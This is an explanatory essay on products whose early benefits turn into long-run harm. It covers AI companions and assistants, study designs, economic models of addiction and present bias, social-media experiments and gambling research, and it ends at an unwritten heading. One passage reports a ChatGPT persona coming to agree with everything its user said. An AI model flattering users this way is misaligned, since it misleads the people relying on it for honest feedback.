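# Products whose early benefits mask growing long-run harm to their users

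## What does it mean for a product to help first and harm later?

Some products make people better off at first and worse off after long use. Researchers have looked for this pattern in gambling and social media, and are now looking for it in chatbots. They suspect that people who use AI companions (chatbots designed or used mainly for friendship, romance or emotional support) might come to depend on them and lose touch with other people. They also suspect that people who use AI assistants (general-purpose systems for getting tasks done or finding things out) might lose skills they no longer practise.

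Nathan was a chatty high-school student when he began staying up at night to talk with characters on Character.AI, a companion app. They discussed life, death and his favourite anime, and he recalls in 404 Media's *Inside ‘AI Addiction’ Support Groups* that it felt like talking to a real friend. During the day he was sad when he could not reach the bots, and his friends noticed that he had gone quiet. At a sleepover in November 2023, while those friends talked around him, he wished he could slip away and open the app. He deleted it the next morning. Later he downloaded it again, used it for a few months and deleted it a second time.

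The suspected harm from AI assistants looks different. In *Stack Underflow*, Malouf (2026), a software engineer at a large technology company with more than ten years of coding experience, describes now pasting much of the daily work into an AI agent, along with colleagues' technical questions, sometimes live during meetings. Malouf then took a coding test, partly for fun. The problem was simple and involved building a tree, a branching data structure that programming students learn early. Malouf could have taught the solution to someone else but could not write the code, and gave up.

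Both stories fit the suspected pattern but don't establish it. Nathan may have turned to the bots because he was already drifting from his friends for some other reason. Malouf might have failed the same test in 2019, since working engineers rarely build trees by hand.

### A three-part test

Write D(t) for the difference that a product makes to someone after a time t of use: how the person is doing, minus how the same person would be doing by then without the product. A product helps first and harms later, in the full sense, if it meets three conditions:

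1. Early gain: D(t) is above zero at first.
2. Later loss: D(t) falls below zero after a period of use.
3. Feedback: the loss itself leads the person to use the product more, or makes it harder to stop.

A delayed harm is a loss that appears only after a period of use. It is also compounding if it grows with continued use and makes further use more likely. Sunbathing is pleasant now and causes skin damage that appears decades later, but the damage doesn't make people sunbathe more, so the harm is delayed but not compounding. The harm from loud headphones is closer to compounding, because people whose hearing has worsened turn the volume up.

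Whether a product helps or harms someone depends on how their life would have gone without it, which nobody can observe directly. A widower who is lonelier after a year with an AI companion may still have gained from it, if the year would have gone worse otherwise. It is also possible for someone's life to improve while they use a product, but by less than it would have without it, in which case they have lost from using it. Users can see the early gain but not the alternative. They may also have present bias, which means giving extra weight to what happens now over everything later.

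*Harmful Traits of AI Companions* (Knox, Bradford and colleagues, 2025) defines harm by a similar comparison, but with two alternatives: a world without the companion and a world with a more responsibly designed one. A companion could leave its users better off than no companion would, yet worse off than a slightly different version would. D(t) uses the first comparison, but the second is the natural one for judging a design. The paper also requires that people end up worse off overall, and it does not count a mere failure to benefit as harm. This is stricter than requiring a later loss, because early gains may outweigh what follows. A product could therefore meet all three conditions and still have been worth using.

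Whether a product seems to help or harm also depends on what one measures. Anthropic's *How AI assistance impacts the formation of coding skills* (2026) reports that research on Claude, the company's assistant, found AI can speed up some tasks by 80%. An engineer with an agent may therefore be well ahead on output but behind on unassisted performance, which is how well a person does a task without the tool. For AI assistants, the gain and the loss will often appear on different measures, so anyone weighing them has to decide how much each one counts.

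### Patterns that look similar

A product's benefit can simply fade. *She fell in love with ChatGPT. Then she ghosted it* (2025), a New York Times article reprinted by Oman Observer, describes Ayrin, a nursing student in her twenties who spent up to 56 hours a week with Leo, a boyfriend persona she had set up on ChatGPT. Leo helped her study and got her to the gym. After some months the chatbot began to agree with everything she said, which made it useless as a sounding board, and keeping it up to date on her life began to feel like a chore. Meanwhile she had made friends in an online group for people with AI partners. She drifted away from Leo and later cancelled her subscription. Other things in her life changed too (she left her husband for a man from the group), but her use fell as the benefit fell. In the compounding pattern, use holds steady or rises while the benefit declines.

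Other harms are present from the start but noticed only later. In a randomised trial by Anthropic, 52 software engineers did a basic coding task, half of them with an AI assistant, and then took a quiz on what they had learnt. The assisted group averaged 50% and the others 67%, according to Scientific American's *Is AI ruining our skills?* This gap opened within one session, so it is not a delayed harm, even though an engineer might discover it only months later, when the assistant is down and the code is broken. Many such gaps would amount to a delayed harm if they added up over a year to a weakness that no single session could produce.

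A product may also attract people who are already in trouble. Laestadius, a researcher interviewed in Scientific American, studied nearly 600 Reddit posts from 2017 to 2021 in which users of Replika, an early companion app, discussed mental health. Many praised the app for helping with conditions they already had and for making them feel less alone. Laestadius also saw an "incredible risk of dependency" in its round-the-clock validation. If an app attracts lonely people, its users will be lonelier than non-users before it has affected them. In a survey that only compares the two groups, this difference would look like harm caused by the app.

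### Four routes from benefit to loss

Tolerance is the most familiar way for a product to help first and harm later. With repetition, the same dose works less well, so the person uses more to get the original effect. A first cup of coffee wakes a person up, but a year later it takes two cups to feel normal. The drive to seek an experience, which psychologists call wanting, can also outlast the pleasure it gives, which they call liking.

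A product can also harm its users by leading them to stop using an ability. Drivers who follow satellite navigation everywhere stop learning the streets. Scientific American describes a 2018 study of accountants who had relied on automated, non-AI software for more than a decade. When they lost the software, they found they had forgotten how to do several routine tasks. As people get worse at a task, the tool becomes more attractive, so they practice the task even less.

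Displacement means that a product takes the place of something better for the user. A man who looks up how to fix a tap no longer asks his neighbour, and over the years he knows the neighbour less well. *AI Deactivation Reduces Loneliness and Increases Social Interaction* (Zhao, Wang and colleagues, 2026) reports that when ChatGPT users were asked to give up AI assistants for two weeks, some turned to relatives for recipes and to colleagues for ideas. This kind of loss is easy to miss because people rarely think of asking for a recipe as social life. It can also compound, because people with fewer friends to ask have more reason to ask a machine.

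The last route is that the product becomes hard to leave. People stay on a messaging app they dislike because all their friends are on it. With AI companions, the difficulty is emotional. Knox and colleagues cite Replika users who felt guilt and shame at the thought of "abandoning" a companion by deleting the account. Users may also not choose when the relationship ends or changes, since a company can withdraw or alter the product. *Chatbot attachment issues* (Boles, 2026) reports a study in which some users grieved when an update changed their companion's personality. Difficulty leaving keeps people using a product after the benefit has gone, though it does not by itself lower their well-being while they stay. This is one form of dependence, which is continued use driven by distress at stopping or by loss of alternatives, even when the product gives little benefit.

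### What each kind of study can show

In a short trial, researchers give the product to a random half of the participants and measure everyone within hours or days. Because the assignment is random, the two groups start out alike on average, and researchers can attribute later differences to the product, allowing for chance variation. Anthropic's coding trial worked this way. This design is good at finding early gains and immediate losses, but it cannot find a loss that takes months to build, so a product that met all three conditions could look excellent in every short trial.

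A long trial keeps randomly assigned groups separate for weeks or months and measures them repeatedly, so it can detect a change in the sign of D(t). It is the most direct test of the first two conditions. But it is expensive, people in the comparison group may start using the product on their own, and the company may change the product during the trial. Zhao and colleagues add that trials that introduce people to AI can only study new adopters, and that the number of non-users is shrinking.

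They ran a deactivation experiment instead, a trial that pays randomly chosen existing users to stop for a time. They enrolled 625 Americans who used ChatGPT for at least 15 minutes a day, installed a browser extension that blocked 36 AI sites, and assigned one group to abstain for fourteen days and the other for a single day. This design reaches people with settled habits, whom the other trials miss. But it measures the effect of stopping, not the effect of never having started. The first days without a habit can be miserable even when the habit does harm. Two weeks is also too short to regain a skill that eroded over two years or to repair a neglected friendship. Both problems make the product look better than it is, so finding a benefit from stopping is stronger evidence than finding none.

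Long-term surveys ask the same people about their product use and well-being several times over months or years, without intervening. They can cover periods too long for a trial. Their main weakness is reverse causation. If heavy users are lonelier, loneliness may have caused the use. For example, 404 Media cites research by OpenAI and MIT that linked heavy ChatGPT use with loneliness and less socialising, but either side of that link could have caused the other. Repeating the survey lets researchers check whether use rises before or after loneliness does, though it doesn't rule out a third cause, such as a divorce, that increases both.

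Workplace records have a similar limit. Scientific American reports that experienced doctors in Poland found precancerous growths in 28.4% of colonoscopies in the three months before they got an AI detection tool. In the three months after, they found growths in 22.4% of the colonoscopies they did without the tool. The drop is worrying, but the figures don't include a group of doctors who never had the tool, so a change in the patients or the workload could have caused it.

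A trial's result depends partly on its comparison group. An AI companion may do well compared with an evening alone but badly compared with a phone call to a friend. Zhao and colleagues had their control group abstain for one day, so that both groups had signed up to give up AI and had gone through the same set-up. This was meant to make participants less likely to report what they thought the researchers hoped for. It probably did not eliminate this bias, since people who give something up for two weeks know that they are the ones making the sacrifice. The trial also took only people willing to abstain for $40 a week, which would tend to exclude those who find it hardest to stop.

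Dropout can bias a randomized trial. In the same trial, 85.9% of the two-week group completed the final survey, against 74.3% of the one-day group, which served as the control. Money may explain the difference, since full compliance earned the two-week group a bonus of $80 and the one-day group $5.71. If the controls who left were the ones whose social lives were improving, the remaining controls would be lonelier than the full group, and the benefit of abstaining would be overestimated. Zhao and colleagues corrected for this statistically and got similar results, but such corrections rely on data collected from the dropouts before they left. About a quarter of the controls were missing at the end. By a rough calculation, they would have had to improve by about 0.4 standard deviations more than the controls who stayed to produce the whole measured difference in loneliness. That is possible,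 though it is four times the size of the effect.

### Effect sizes, and why small ones need large studies

A standard deviation (SD) is the usual spread of scores among people, and researchers use it to compare effects measured on different scales. On an IQ test, where the SD is 15 points, an effect of 0.1 SD is 1.5 points, enough to move a person from the 50th percentile to about the 54th. Zhao and colleagues found that two weeks without AI lowered loneliness by 0.10 SD relative to the control group.

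Nobody could see such a change in a single person, and a study needs many people to see it at all. With n people in each group, chance alone makes the two averages differ by about √(2/n) SD, the standard error. By convention a result counts as statistically significant when it exceeds 1.96 standard errors. For a study to pass that bar 80% of the time, the true effect has to lie a further 0.84 standard errors above it, or 2.8 in all. Solving for n gives the number needed per group to detect an effect of d:

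n = 2 × 2.8² / d²

Halving the effect quadruples the number of people needed. An effect of 0.1 SD requires about 1,570 people per group, and an effect of 0.3 SD requires about 175.

Measuring the same people repeatedly reduces the required sample size. People differ a great deal in how lonely they usually are, and comparing each person with their own earlier score removes much of that variation. If scores before and after correlate at r, the required sample size is multiplied by 1 − r², so a correlation of 0.8 cuts it from 1,568 to about 565. Zhao and colleagues planned their sample to detect effects of 0.3 SD or more, and measured loneliness in five surveys. Their published p-value of 0.028 implies a standard error of about 0.045 SD, compared with 0.08 SD for a simple comparison of groups that size.

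Even so, the result was barely statistically significant. With that standard error, the plausible range for the true effect runs from about 0.01 to 0.19 SD, and no estimate below about 0.09 would have been significant. Significant results from studies this imprecise tend to overstate the true effect, because if chance had produced a lower estimate, it would have counted as a null result.

Average harm can also be small because few users are harmed. Suppose one user in twenty loses one standard deviation (SD) of well-being, a severe decline, and the other nineteen lose nothing. The average loss is 0.05 SD. A simple two-group comparison would need about 6,270 people per group to detect it, roughly twenty times as many in total as Zhao and colleagues enrolled.

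## Why would people keep using a product that leaves them worse off?

One answer from economics is that people foresee the harm and accept it. *A Theory of Rational Addiction* (Becker and Murphy, 1988) argues that even strong addictions are usually rational, in that addicts follow a consistent plan that takes the future into account. A rival answer is that people give too much weight to the present and so repeatedly break their own plans. The two theories predict much of the same behaviour but have different implications for whether anyone should try to change it.

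### Rational addiction

In Becker and Murphy's model, past use builds up a stock that fades if the person stops. With a harmful good, a larger stock lowers well-being and makes the same dose less satisfying. The good is also habit-forming, because a larger stock makes using more attractive compared with abstaining, so use today raises the desire to use tomorrow. The model assumes the user knows all this. A rational smoker therefore adds the value of the future harm to the shop price of each cigarette, and smokes it only if it is worth the total.

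Becker and Murphy's model can explain some behaviour that looks irrational. For strongly addictive goods, use climbs once a person's accumulated past use passes a certain level, and dwindles to nothing if it stays below that level. The stress of a divorce or of fighting in a war can push someone past this point and leave them addicted after the stress has ended. Quitting abruptly also makes sense in the model, because the long-term gain is larger than the short-term loss, even though that loss is large. Becker and Murphy compare smokers who say they want to quit but can't with single people who say they want to marry but can't. They argue that both will act when they find a way to make the benefits of changing outweigh the drawbacks.

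A product could therefore bring an early gain, a later loss and a growing habit, and still be a good choice for someone who expected all three. Becker and Murphy accept that many addicts are unhappy, since people often turn to addictive goods after a bereavement or a job loss. But they argue that these people would be "even more unhappy" without those goods.

Some evidence suggests that smokers look ahead. Becker and Murphy point out that cigarette consumption per person had fallen by 34% eleven years after the US Surgeon General's first report on smoking, in 1964. Their model also predicts that smokers will cut down when they expect a price rise, because a habit is worth less if it will soon cost more to keep up. Gruber and Köszegi (2001), in *Is Addiction “Rational”?*, tested this prediction with American birth records, which show whether the mother smoked. Mothers smoked less once their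 state had enacted a cigarette tax rise, even before it took effect.

People can look ahead and still fail to keep to their plans. Gruber and Köszegi cite a survey of high-school seniors who smoked. Among those who smoked more than a pack a day, 74% of the ones who expected to have stopped five years later were still smoking, compared with 72% of the ones who expected to still be smoking.

### Present bias

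O'Donoghue and Rabin (1999), in *Doing It Now or Later*, give an example of a plan that doesn't last. In February, nearly everyone would rather do seven hours of an unpleasant job on 1 April than eight hours on 15 April. When 1 April arrives, most people are tempted to put the job off because they would have to do it today, even though they have learned nothing new about it.

Write u for how well off a person is on a given day. A present-biased person on day t tries to maximise:

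uₜ + β(δuₜ₊₁ + δ²uₜ₊₂ + δ³uₜ₊₃ + …)

Here δ measures ordinary patience. At δ = 0.99, each further day counts 1% less than the one before. β measures present bias, and it reduces the weight of everything after today by the same proportion. If β = 1, there is no present bias, and a plan that looks best today will still look best tomorrow. If β is below 1, tomorrow gets its full weight only when it arrives, and the person may then abandon the plan.

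### A worked example

Suppose each daily use of a product gives 10 points of enjoyment now and takes away 2 points on each of the next eight days. With δ = 1, β is the only discount on the later loss. A person with β = 1 counts the full loss, gets 10 − 16 = −6, and declines. A person with β = 0.5 counts only half the loss, gets 10 − 8 = +2, and uses the product.

The same person plans not to use the product tomorrow. Today, they give half weight to both tomorrow's enjoyment and the later harm, so the value of using it tomorrow is 0.5 × (10 − 16) = −3. When tomorrow comes, the enjoyment is immediate and gets full weight, so the value of using it is +2 again. The person therefore uses the product every day while always planning to stop the next day.

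The costs build up as the days pass:

| Day | Well-being with daily use | Running total | Well-being after quitting from long-term use |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | +10 | 10 | −16 |
| 2 | +8 | 18 | −14 |
| 3 | +6 | 24 | −12 |
| 4 | +4 | 28 | −10 |
| 5 | +2 | 30 | −8 |
| 6 | 0 | 30 | −6 |
| 7 | −2 | 28 | −4 |
| 8 | −4 | 24 | −2 |
| 9 | −6 | 18 | 0 |
| 10 | −6 | 12 | 0 |
| 11 | −6 | 6 | 0 |
| 12 | −6 | 0 | 0 |

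Daily well-being falls to zero on day 6 and settles at −6 from day 9. The running total is back to zero on day 12, and the user loses another 6 points every day after that. A seven-day trial would record a total gain of 28 points. If everyone stopped when the trial ended, they would still lose 70 points afterwards, so the week's use would leave them 42 points worse off.

Quitting also looks bad at first. Someone who stops after long use loses the day's 10 points but still suffers the delayed harm from the previous eight days, so they score −16 on the first day instead of the usual −6. For the first five days, quitting feels worse than continuing, and the quitter doesn't recover the lost points until day 12. A trial that paid long-term users to stop for a week would find them 28 points worse off in total than if they had continued. The product would then look beneficial in short trials of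 both starting and stopping, despite doing lasting harm. In a two-week trial, the quitters would come out 12 points ahead.

The harm in this example is delayed, but it does not lead to more use. The harm from past use arrives whatever the person does today, so using the product is worth +2 on both the first day and the hundredth. The harm would increase use only if the example included habit formation.

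### Naivety and the habit trap

O'Donoghue and Rabin (2002), in *Addiction and Present-Biased Preferences*, model a habit by assuming that past use hurts more on days when the person abstains. Suppose, in the example, that each use in the last eight days takes one further point off any day without the product. The first day after quitting is then −24, and the quitter doesn't break even until day 18. Putting off quitting by a day gains 18 points immediately and loses 24 later, which a person with β = 0.5 counts as 12. Delay therefore seems to gain 6 points, compared with 2 without the habit.

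Whether people quit depends on naivety, which means failing, wholly or partly, to foresee one's own present bias. A fully naive person believes they will quit tomorrow, so one more day of use seems to do little harm, and they reason the same way the next day. A fully aware person knows that delaying will be just as tempting tomorrow.

Being aware of a self-control problem does not always help. O'Donoghue and Rabin show that people who expect to give in later may decide they might as well give in now, though they may also hold back today to weaken the later temptation. Their main result is that present bias is a plausible cause of severely harmful addiction only when people are at least partly naive about their future self-control. If temptation is strongest in youth and then fades, anyone may get addicted while young, but the addiction severely harms only naive people, who start when temptation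 is strong and then keep putting off quitting.

People show some awareness of their present bias when they restrict their own future choices. Gruber and Köszegi describe a study in which smokers tore up a dollar bill for every cigarette above their daily limit. A person with no present bias would gain nothing by doing this. In the basic example, which leaves out the habit, an aware user would give up to 3 points to have tomorrow's use blocked, while a naive user would see no need for the block. Nathan, the student who deleted Character.AI twice, may have been trying to restrict himself the same way, though he could undo it by downloading the app again.

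Triviza (2024), in *Optimal pricing scheme for addictive goods*, found that a seller facing naive buyers does best by charging a fixed fee and pricing the first units below cost and later ones above cost.

### Not knowing about the harm, or blaming something else

People can overuse a product without any present bias (β = 1). Suppose someone thinks each use will take away 1 point a day for eight days, when it really takes away 2. They expect a net gain of 10 − 8 = 2 points, so they use the product daily, just as the present-biased person does. But they also plan to use it tomorrow, and would pay nothing to have it blocked. Information is enough to help them, because they will stop once they learn the true harm. The present-biased person already knows the harm and needs help sticking to a plan.

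People probably kept smoking both because they underestimated the danger and because they found it hard to quit. The fall in consumption after 1964 suggests that many smokers had not known how dangerous it was. But information was not enough for everyone. According to figures that Gruber and Köszegi cite, 38 million of America's 46 million smokers in 1993 had tried to stop, and 54% of serious attempts failed within a week.

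Someone may also feel the harm but blame it on something else. A man who grows lonelier while using an AI companion might blame a move to a new city. He could accept a general warning about such products and still think it doesn't apply to him. Trying a day without the companion might mislead him further. In the example, the first day off is 10 points worse than a normal day, which looks like proof the product helps. He would need a longer break, or a record of his mood over several months, to see the connection.

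This mistake can make the harm compound even if he hasn't formed a habit. If the companion is making him lonelier, he may talk to it more to relieve the loneliness, which can make him lonelier still.

### A tax on the harm people ignore

A present-biased person ignores a share 1 − β of the later cost, which in the example is (1 − 0.5) × 16 = 8 points. A tax of 8 points, paid at the moment of use, corrects the decision. The person now values use at 10 − 8 − 8 = −6, the same as an untaxed person with β = 1. A tax of 3 would also stop them here, but on a day when the product gave 14 points of enjoyment, they would still use it, because 14 − 8 − 3 = +3, even though the true value is 14 − 16 = −2. With a tax of 8, they use it only when the enjoyment exceeds the full cost of 16.

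Gruber and Köszegi applied this reasoning to cigarettes. They combined a standard estimate of the value of a year of life with the finding that smokers die an average of 6.1 years early, and put the harm to the smoker at $30.45 a pack. With a mild present bias of β = 0.9, a smoker ignores a tenth of this, or about $3. They recommend a lower tax, of at least $1 a pack on top of any tax for the harm to other people, because smoking is habit-forming and smokers who know about their self-control problem already cut down to weaken future temptation. Naive smokers don't, and would need a higher tax.

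Gruber and Köszegi assumed the value of β in this calculation, choosing a cautious figure in light of psychology experiments. Their smoking data were too imprecise to distinguish present bias from rational addiction. The calculation also requires an estimate of the harm from one more use. Decades of death records make that estimate possible for cigarettes, but no comparable records exist for an hour with a chatbot.

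A tax also falls on people who don't need it. A person with β = 1 who gets 20 points from each use gains 4 after all costs, but a tax of 8 would make them stop. O'Donoghue and Rabin (2005), in *Optimal taxes for sin goods*, find that taxes can generally raise welfare overall if the government returns the money to consumers. They add that selling licences, which make people decide in advance how much they will consume, is sometimes better. Present bias has less influence on a choice made in advance.

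### The *Digital Addiction* experiment

In *Digital Addiction* (2021), Allcott, Gentzkow and Song measured habit formation, self-control problems and naivety in one experiment. In spring 2020 they recruited about 2,000 American adults through Facebook and Instagram adverts, and analysed the 1,933 who completed the study. An app on each person's Android phone recorded their time on Facebook, Instagram, Twitter, Snapchat, YouTube and web browsers, which averaged 153 minutes a day.

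The researchers paid a random quarter of participants $2.50 for each hour they cut from their use over three weeks. Use fell by 56 minutes a day, or 39%, compared with the control group. It was still 19 minutes a day lower in the three weeks after the payments ended, and 12 minutes lower in the three weeks after that. This is evidence of habit formation, because the effect outlasted the payments.

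Participants knew about the payments three weeks ahead. If they had taken the habit into account, they would have started cutting down early to make the paid weeks easier, as the mothers in Gruber and Köszegi's data did before a tax rise. Allcott and colleagues estimate that the early reduction was only 12% of what a fully forward-looking person would have made. Yet participants knew about the habit, and when asked, they correctly predicted that the payments would keep affecting their use after the payments ended.

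The researchers also gave a random 60% of participants a tool for setting their own daily time limits on each app. Changes to a limit took effect the next day. Most people could "snooze" a limit for more time, some immediately and others after a wait of up to 20 minutes. Setting a limit was optional, but 89% set one strict enough to restrict their usual use at some point, and 78% still had one in the last three weeks. The tool reduced use of the six apps by 22 minutes a day, or 16%, over twelve weeks, though about half of that time went to other apps on the phone. Participants had guidance in setting their limits during the surveys, and Allcott and colleagues expect that the tool alone would have had less effect.

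People also valued the restriction, and were willing to give up an average of $4.20 to keep the tool for three weeks. Ignorance of the harm doesn't easily explain this, since someone who thinks their use is harmless has no reason to pay for a limit on it.

To measure naivety, the researchers asked participants to predict their own use and offered a reward for accuracy. People in the control group used the apps for 6.1 minutes a day more than they had predicted, an error of about 4%, even though the survey had just shown them their recent average. In the researchers' model, even this small error means that people underestimated their own temptation by about a quarter.

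Effects on well-being were modest. The payments raised an overall index by 0.09 standard deviations, mainly through better concentration and less distraction. The limits raised it by 0.04, which could have been due to chance. Neither had a significant effect on happiness, life satisfaction, anxiety or depression.

### How far the 31% depends on the model

Allcott and colleagues conclude that self-control problems cause 31% of social media use, or 48 minutes a day. They first use the payments to estimate how people respond to a price. A payment of $2.50 an hour reduced use by 56 minutes. The time limits reduced use by 24 minutes in their first three weeks, about as much as a charge of $1.09 an hour would have. The researchers take $1.09 an hour as the strength of temptation, and also as their estimate of the tax that would reduce use to what people would choose for themselves in advance. Their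 model treats temptation as an extra pull at the moment of use instead of using β, but it makes similar predictions.

Those 24 minutes are half of the 48, and the rest comes from habit formation. In the model, people who use less this month want to use less next month, and the reduction eventually doubles. The model therefore predicts that the effect of the limits would grow over the twelve weeks of the experiment, but it shrank slightly, to 19 minutes a day in the last week. Allcott and colleagues suggest that people may have lost the motivation to use the limits, or that habits respond differently to limits and to prices. Without the doubling, the estimate would be about 16% of use.

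Other assumptions probably make the estimate too low. The main calculation assumes the limits removed self-control problems entirely, although people often snoozed the limits. Other ways of measuring temptation put it between about $1 and $3 an hour, and most imply a larger share of use. Adjusting the sample to look more like the US population also raised the estimate. So the experiment is good evidence that self-control problems cause a substantial share of use, but weaker evidence that the share is 31%.

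People also vary widely around the average. In a 2026 policy brief, also called *Digital addiction*, Allcott, Gentzkow and Song report that self-control problems add less than 10 minutes to daily use for 22% of participants and more than 100 minutes for 13%. They also note that the experiment took place early in the pandemic, before short videos became so popular, and included no one under 18.

The 31% doesn't measure harm either. People can use something more than they would like and still be better off having it. The brief estimates the loss from overuse at $4.62 per person every three weeks, or about $20 billion a year across American users. It also cites estimates that individual platforms are worth between $50 billion and more than $300 billion a year to their American users. However, the $4.62 leaves out any effect of past use on a person's well-being now, including delayed harm, which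 the experiment couldn't measure. The experiment therefore shows that people use social media more than they plan to, but not whether long use makes them worse off. Experiments that pay people to quit social media address that more directly.

### Does choosing something show that it is good for you?

Economists usually treat people's choices as the best evidence of what is good for them. On this view, if someone opens an app every night, an outsider would need a good reason to say they would be better off without it. O'Donoghue and Rabin (2003) reply in *Studying Optimal Paternalism* that economists "will and should be ignored" if they insist that becoming a heroin addict must be best for the addict simply because the addict chose it.

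Relying on choice is a problem when people are present-biased, because their choices conflict. Participants in the *Digital Addiction* experiment chose to open Facebook, but they also chose to give up money for a tool that would keep them off it. Someone who wants to respect their choices has to decide which one to respect. Gruber and Köszegi side with the long-run plan, because the person would follow that plan if voting on a tax that started tomorrow.

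In the worked example, never using the product is better than using it daily, whichever day the person judges from. On day 1, using the product that day is worth 2 points to them, but avoiding use the next day is worth 3, so they would give up the first to get the second. On any later day, they would also be glad to avoid the harm from earlier use. The example therefore doesn't depend on whether people's plans should override their enjoyment, which is a fair question because plans can be too strict and people sometimes resolve to give up things that do them good. Gruber and Köszegi prove a similar result in their model, where a small tax leaves the person better off, as judged at every point in their life, if the government returns the revenue.

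The objection is much stronger when someone's choices don't conflict. In the *Digital Addiction* experiment, 42% of participants said they used their phones the right amount. If a person uses a product, plans to keep using it and doesn't want a limit, nothing in their behaviour suggests present bias. They might still be unaware of a harm or be blaming it on something else, but showing that would require evidence of the harm itself.

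## What does research on gambling say about dependence on AI?

The effects of gambling losses show up in credit files and bankruptcy records, so researchers can look for harm without relying on what gamblers report. Gambling was the first behaviour that psychiatrists classed with drug addictions. The criteria for gambling addiction have since shaped how researchers assess dependence on video games and, more recently, chatbots.

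### What counts as a gambling or gaming disorder

The American Psychiatric Association first listed "pathological gambling" in its diagnostic manual in 1980, among disorders of impulse control such as kleptomania. Over the next three decades, researchers found that problem gamblers resembled people addicted to drugs in many ways. The gamblers had cravings, needed bigger bets for the same excitement and became irritable when they stopped. In 2013 the manual's fifth edition, DSM-5, renamed the condition "gambling disorder" and moved it to the chapter on addictions, where it is still the only disorder that doesn't involve a substance.

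A diagnosis requires problem gambling that causes significant impairment or distress, with at least four of these signs within twelve months:

1. Betting increasing amounts to get the same excitement
2. Restlessness or irritability when trying to cut down
3. Repeated failed attempts to cut down or stop
4. Preoccupation with gambling
5. Gambling when distressed
6. Chasing losses, which means coming back another day to win the money back
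7. Lying about how much one gambles
8. Endangering or losing a relationship, job or education because of gambling
9. Relying on others for money after gambling losses

None of the nine diagnostic criteria for gambling disorder sets a limit on hours or money. A retired man can spend every afternoon at the racetrack without having the disorder, if he can afford his losses and stops when he wants to.

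The World Health Organization added gaming disorder to its manual, ICD-11, which came into effect in 2022. A diagnosis requires poor control over gaming, giving it priority over other interests and daily activities, and continuing or escalating it despite negative consequences. The pattern must also seriously impair the person's life, normally for at least a year. DSM-5 lists a similar condition only as a subject for further research. Neither manual has a diagnosis for the use of AI.

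### Wanting without liking

In *The neural basis of drug craving* (1993), the psychologists Terry Robinson and Kent Berridge proposed that the brain produces wanting and liking through partly separate systems, and that addiction strengthens wanting but not liking. If so, people may crave things they don't expect to enjoy, contrary to the usual assumption.

Much of the evidence comes from animals. Rats that have lost nearly all their dopamine, a chemical messenger in the brain, will starve with food in front of them. But if an experimenter puts sugar in their mouths, they lick their lips as other rats do, which suggests that they still like it. Mice with unusually high dopamine work harder than other mice for a sweet reward but show no more sign of pleasure when they get it.

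Robinson and Berridge argue that repeated drug use makes the dopamine system overreact to anything associated with the drug. The sight of a syringe or a familiar street corner sets off a stronger urge each time, while the pleasure of taking the drug stays the same or declines. This change can last for years, which would explain why people relapse long after their withdrawal symptoms have ended.

If wanting something no longer depends on liking it, people may feel driven to do things they no longer enjoy even at the time, and learning about the long-run harm would do little to weaken the urge. Economic models of addiction don't usually allow for this, since they assume that each use brings some real benefit at the time.

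The theory applies less clearly to gambling, which puts no drug into the brain. Some people with Parkinson's disease start gambling compulsively when they take medicines that imitate dopamine, and often stop when they come off the medicines. So dopamine can drive gambling, but this doesn't show that ordinary gambling changes the dopamine system the way drugs do.

### Unpredictable rewards and fast play

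In the 1950s the psychologist B. F. Skinner and his colleagues compared ways of rewarding pigeons for pecking a disc. Pigeons that got food after an unpredictable number of pecks worked fast and kept pecking long after the food stopped. Pigeons that got food for every peck gave up much sooner. A likely reason is that a bird used to long runs without food can't easily tell when the rewards have ended for good. Slot machines pay out on the same kind of schedule.

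Unpredictability may also increase wanting directly. In a 2013 experiment by Patrick Anselme, Mike Robinson and Kent Berridge, rats became more drawn to a lever that signalled sugar unreliably than to one that signalled it every time.

Fast play leads people to place more bets. *Gambling, Sports Betting, and Prediction Markets*, a chapter of an online marketing textbook, describes how betting on the next play of a match instead of the final score cuts the wait for a result from hours to seconds. Each result then arrives in time to prompt another bet. The average loss is the number of bets times the stake times the bookmaker's margin, so at a margin of 7.5%, one $10 bet on a match costs 75 cents on average, while forty $10 bets during the match cost $30.

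The chapter also cites research on why people keep gambling. Roulette players bet more after a near-miss. In experiments, people making a series of bets wagered different amounts than they had planned, depending on whether they had been winning or losing.

### How long the harm takes to appear

*Rapid Onset of Pathological Gambling in Machine Gamblers* (Robert Breen and Mark Zimmerman, 2002) compared people in treatment for gambling problems. Those who mainly played machines had gone from regular gambling to a disorder in about 1.1 years on average, compared with about 3.6 years for those who preferred older forms, such as cards or horse racing. The difference fits the idea that fast play speeds up the harm, but it could also arise because people prone to losing control prefer machines. The study was small, relied on participants' memories and included only people who had developed the disorder,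 so it can't show how many gamblers develop it. Even the machine players took about a year to develop a disorder, which is far longer than most chatbot trials last.

Legal sports betting in the United States provides evidence on a much larger scale. A 2018 Supreme Court ruling let each state decide whether to allow it. States legalised it at different times, and many allowed betting in shops before they allowed it online. Researchers can therefore check whether people's finances worsened more in states with legal betting than in states that had not yet legalised it.

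*The Financial Consequences of Legalized Sports Gambling* (Hollenbeck, Larsen and Proserpio, 2024) used credit reports to make this comparison, and its estimates have changed considerably between versions. A policy brief from the University of Michigan (2026) cites the early finding that bankruptcy filings rose by 25–30% within four years of online betting becoming legal. According to the textbook chapter, an April 2025 revision put the increase in the likelihood of bankruptcy at about 10%, with effects appearing roughly two years after legalisation. The harm fell overwhelmingly on people who already had poor credit.

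The journal version of *The Financial Consequences of Legalized Sports Gambling* (2026) again links legal betting to more bankruptcies and more missed payments on credit cards and car loans. Average credit scores fell by 0.7 points after states legalised any sports betting, and by about 12 points when states that already had betting shops added online betting. The April 2025 version put the online effect at 2.75 points. Part of the higher estimate may come from a change in which states the authors compared. All the versions find harm, and the last two find that online betting does more harm, but the size of the effect is still uncertain.

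The two-year lag doesn't measure how long betting takes to harm one person. New customers join every year, and a losing bettor can run down their savings and then borrow for months before going bankrupt. Some harm may take much longer to show. The textbook chapter describes a study by Baker and colleagues (2026) in which households put about 20% less into investment accounts after legalisation, and the heaviest bettors cut their deposits by more than half. A bettor might not notice the missing savings until retirement.

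Some people dispute that legal betting has caused widespread financial harm. InGame, a gambling trade publication, reports an analysis that found no wave of bankruptcies in national figures. Bankruptcies rose by 13.7% in 2024, and by 13.6% in states with legal betting. But many of those states had legalised betting years earlier, so any earlier rise in bankruptcies would not show up in the 2024 growth rate. According to the analysis, betting may still have harmed particular groups.

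### Does heavy AI use meet the criteria?

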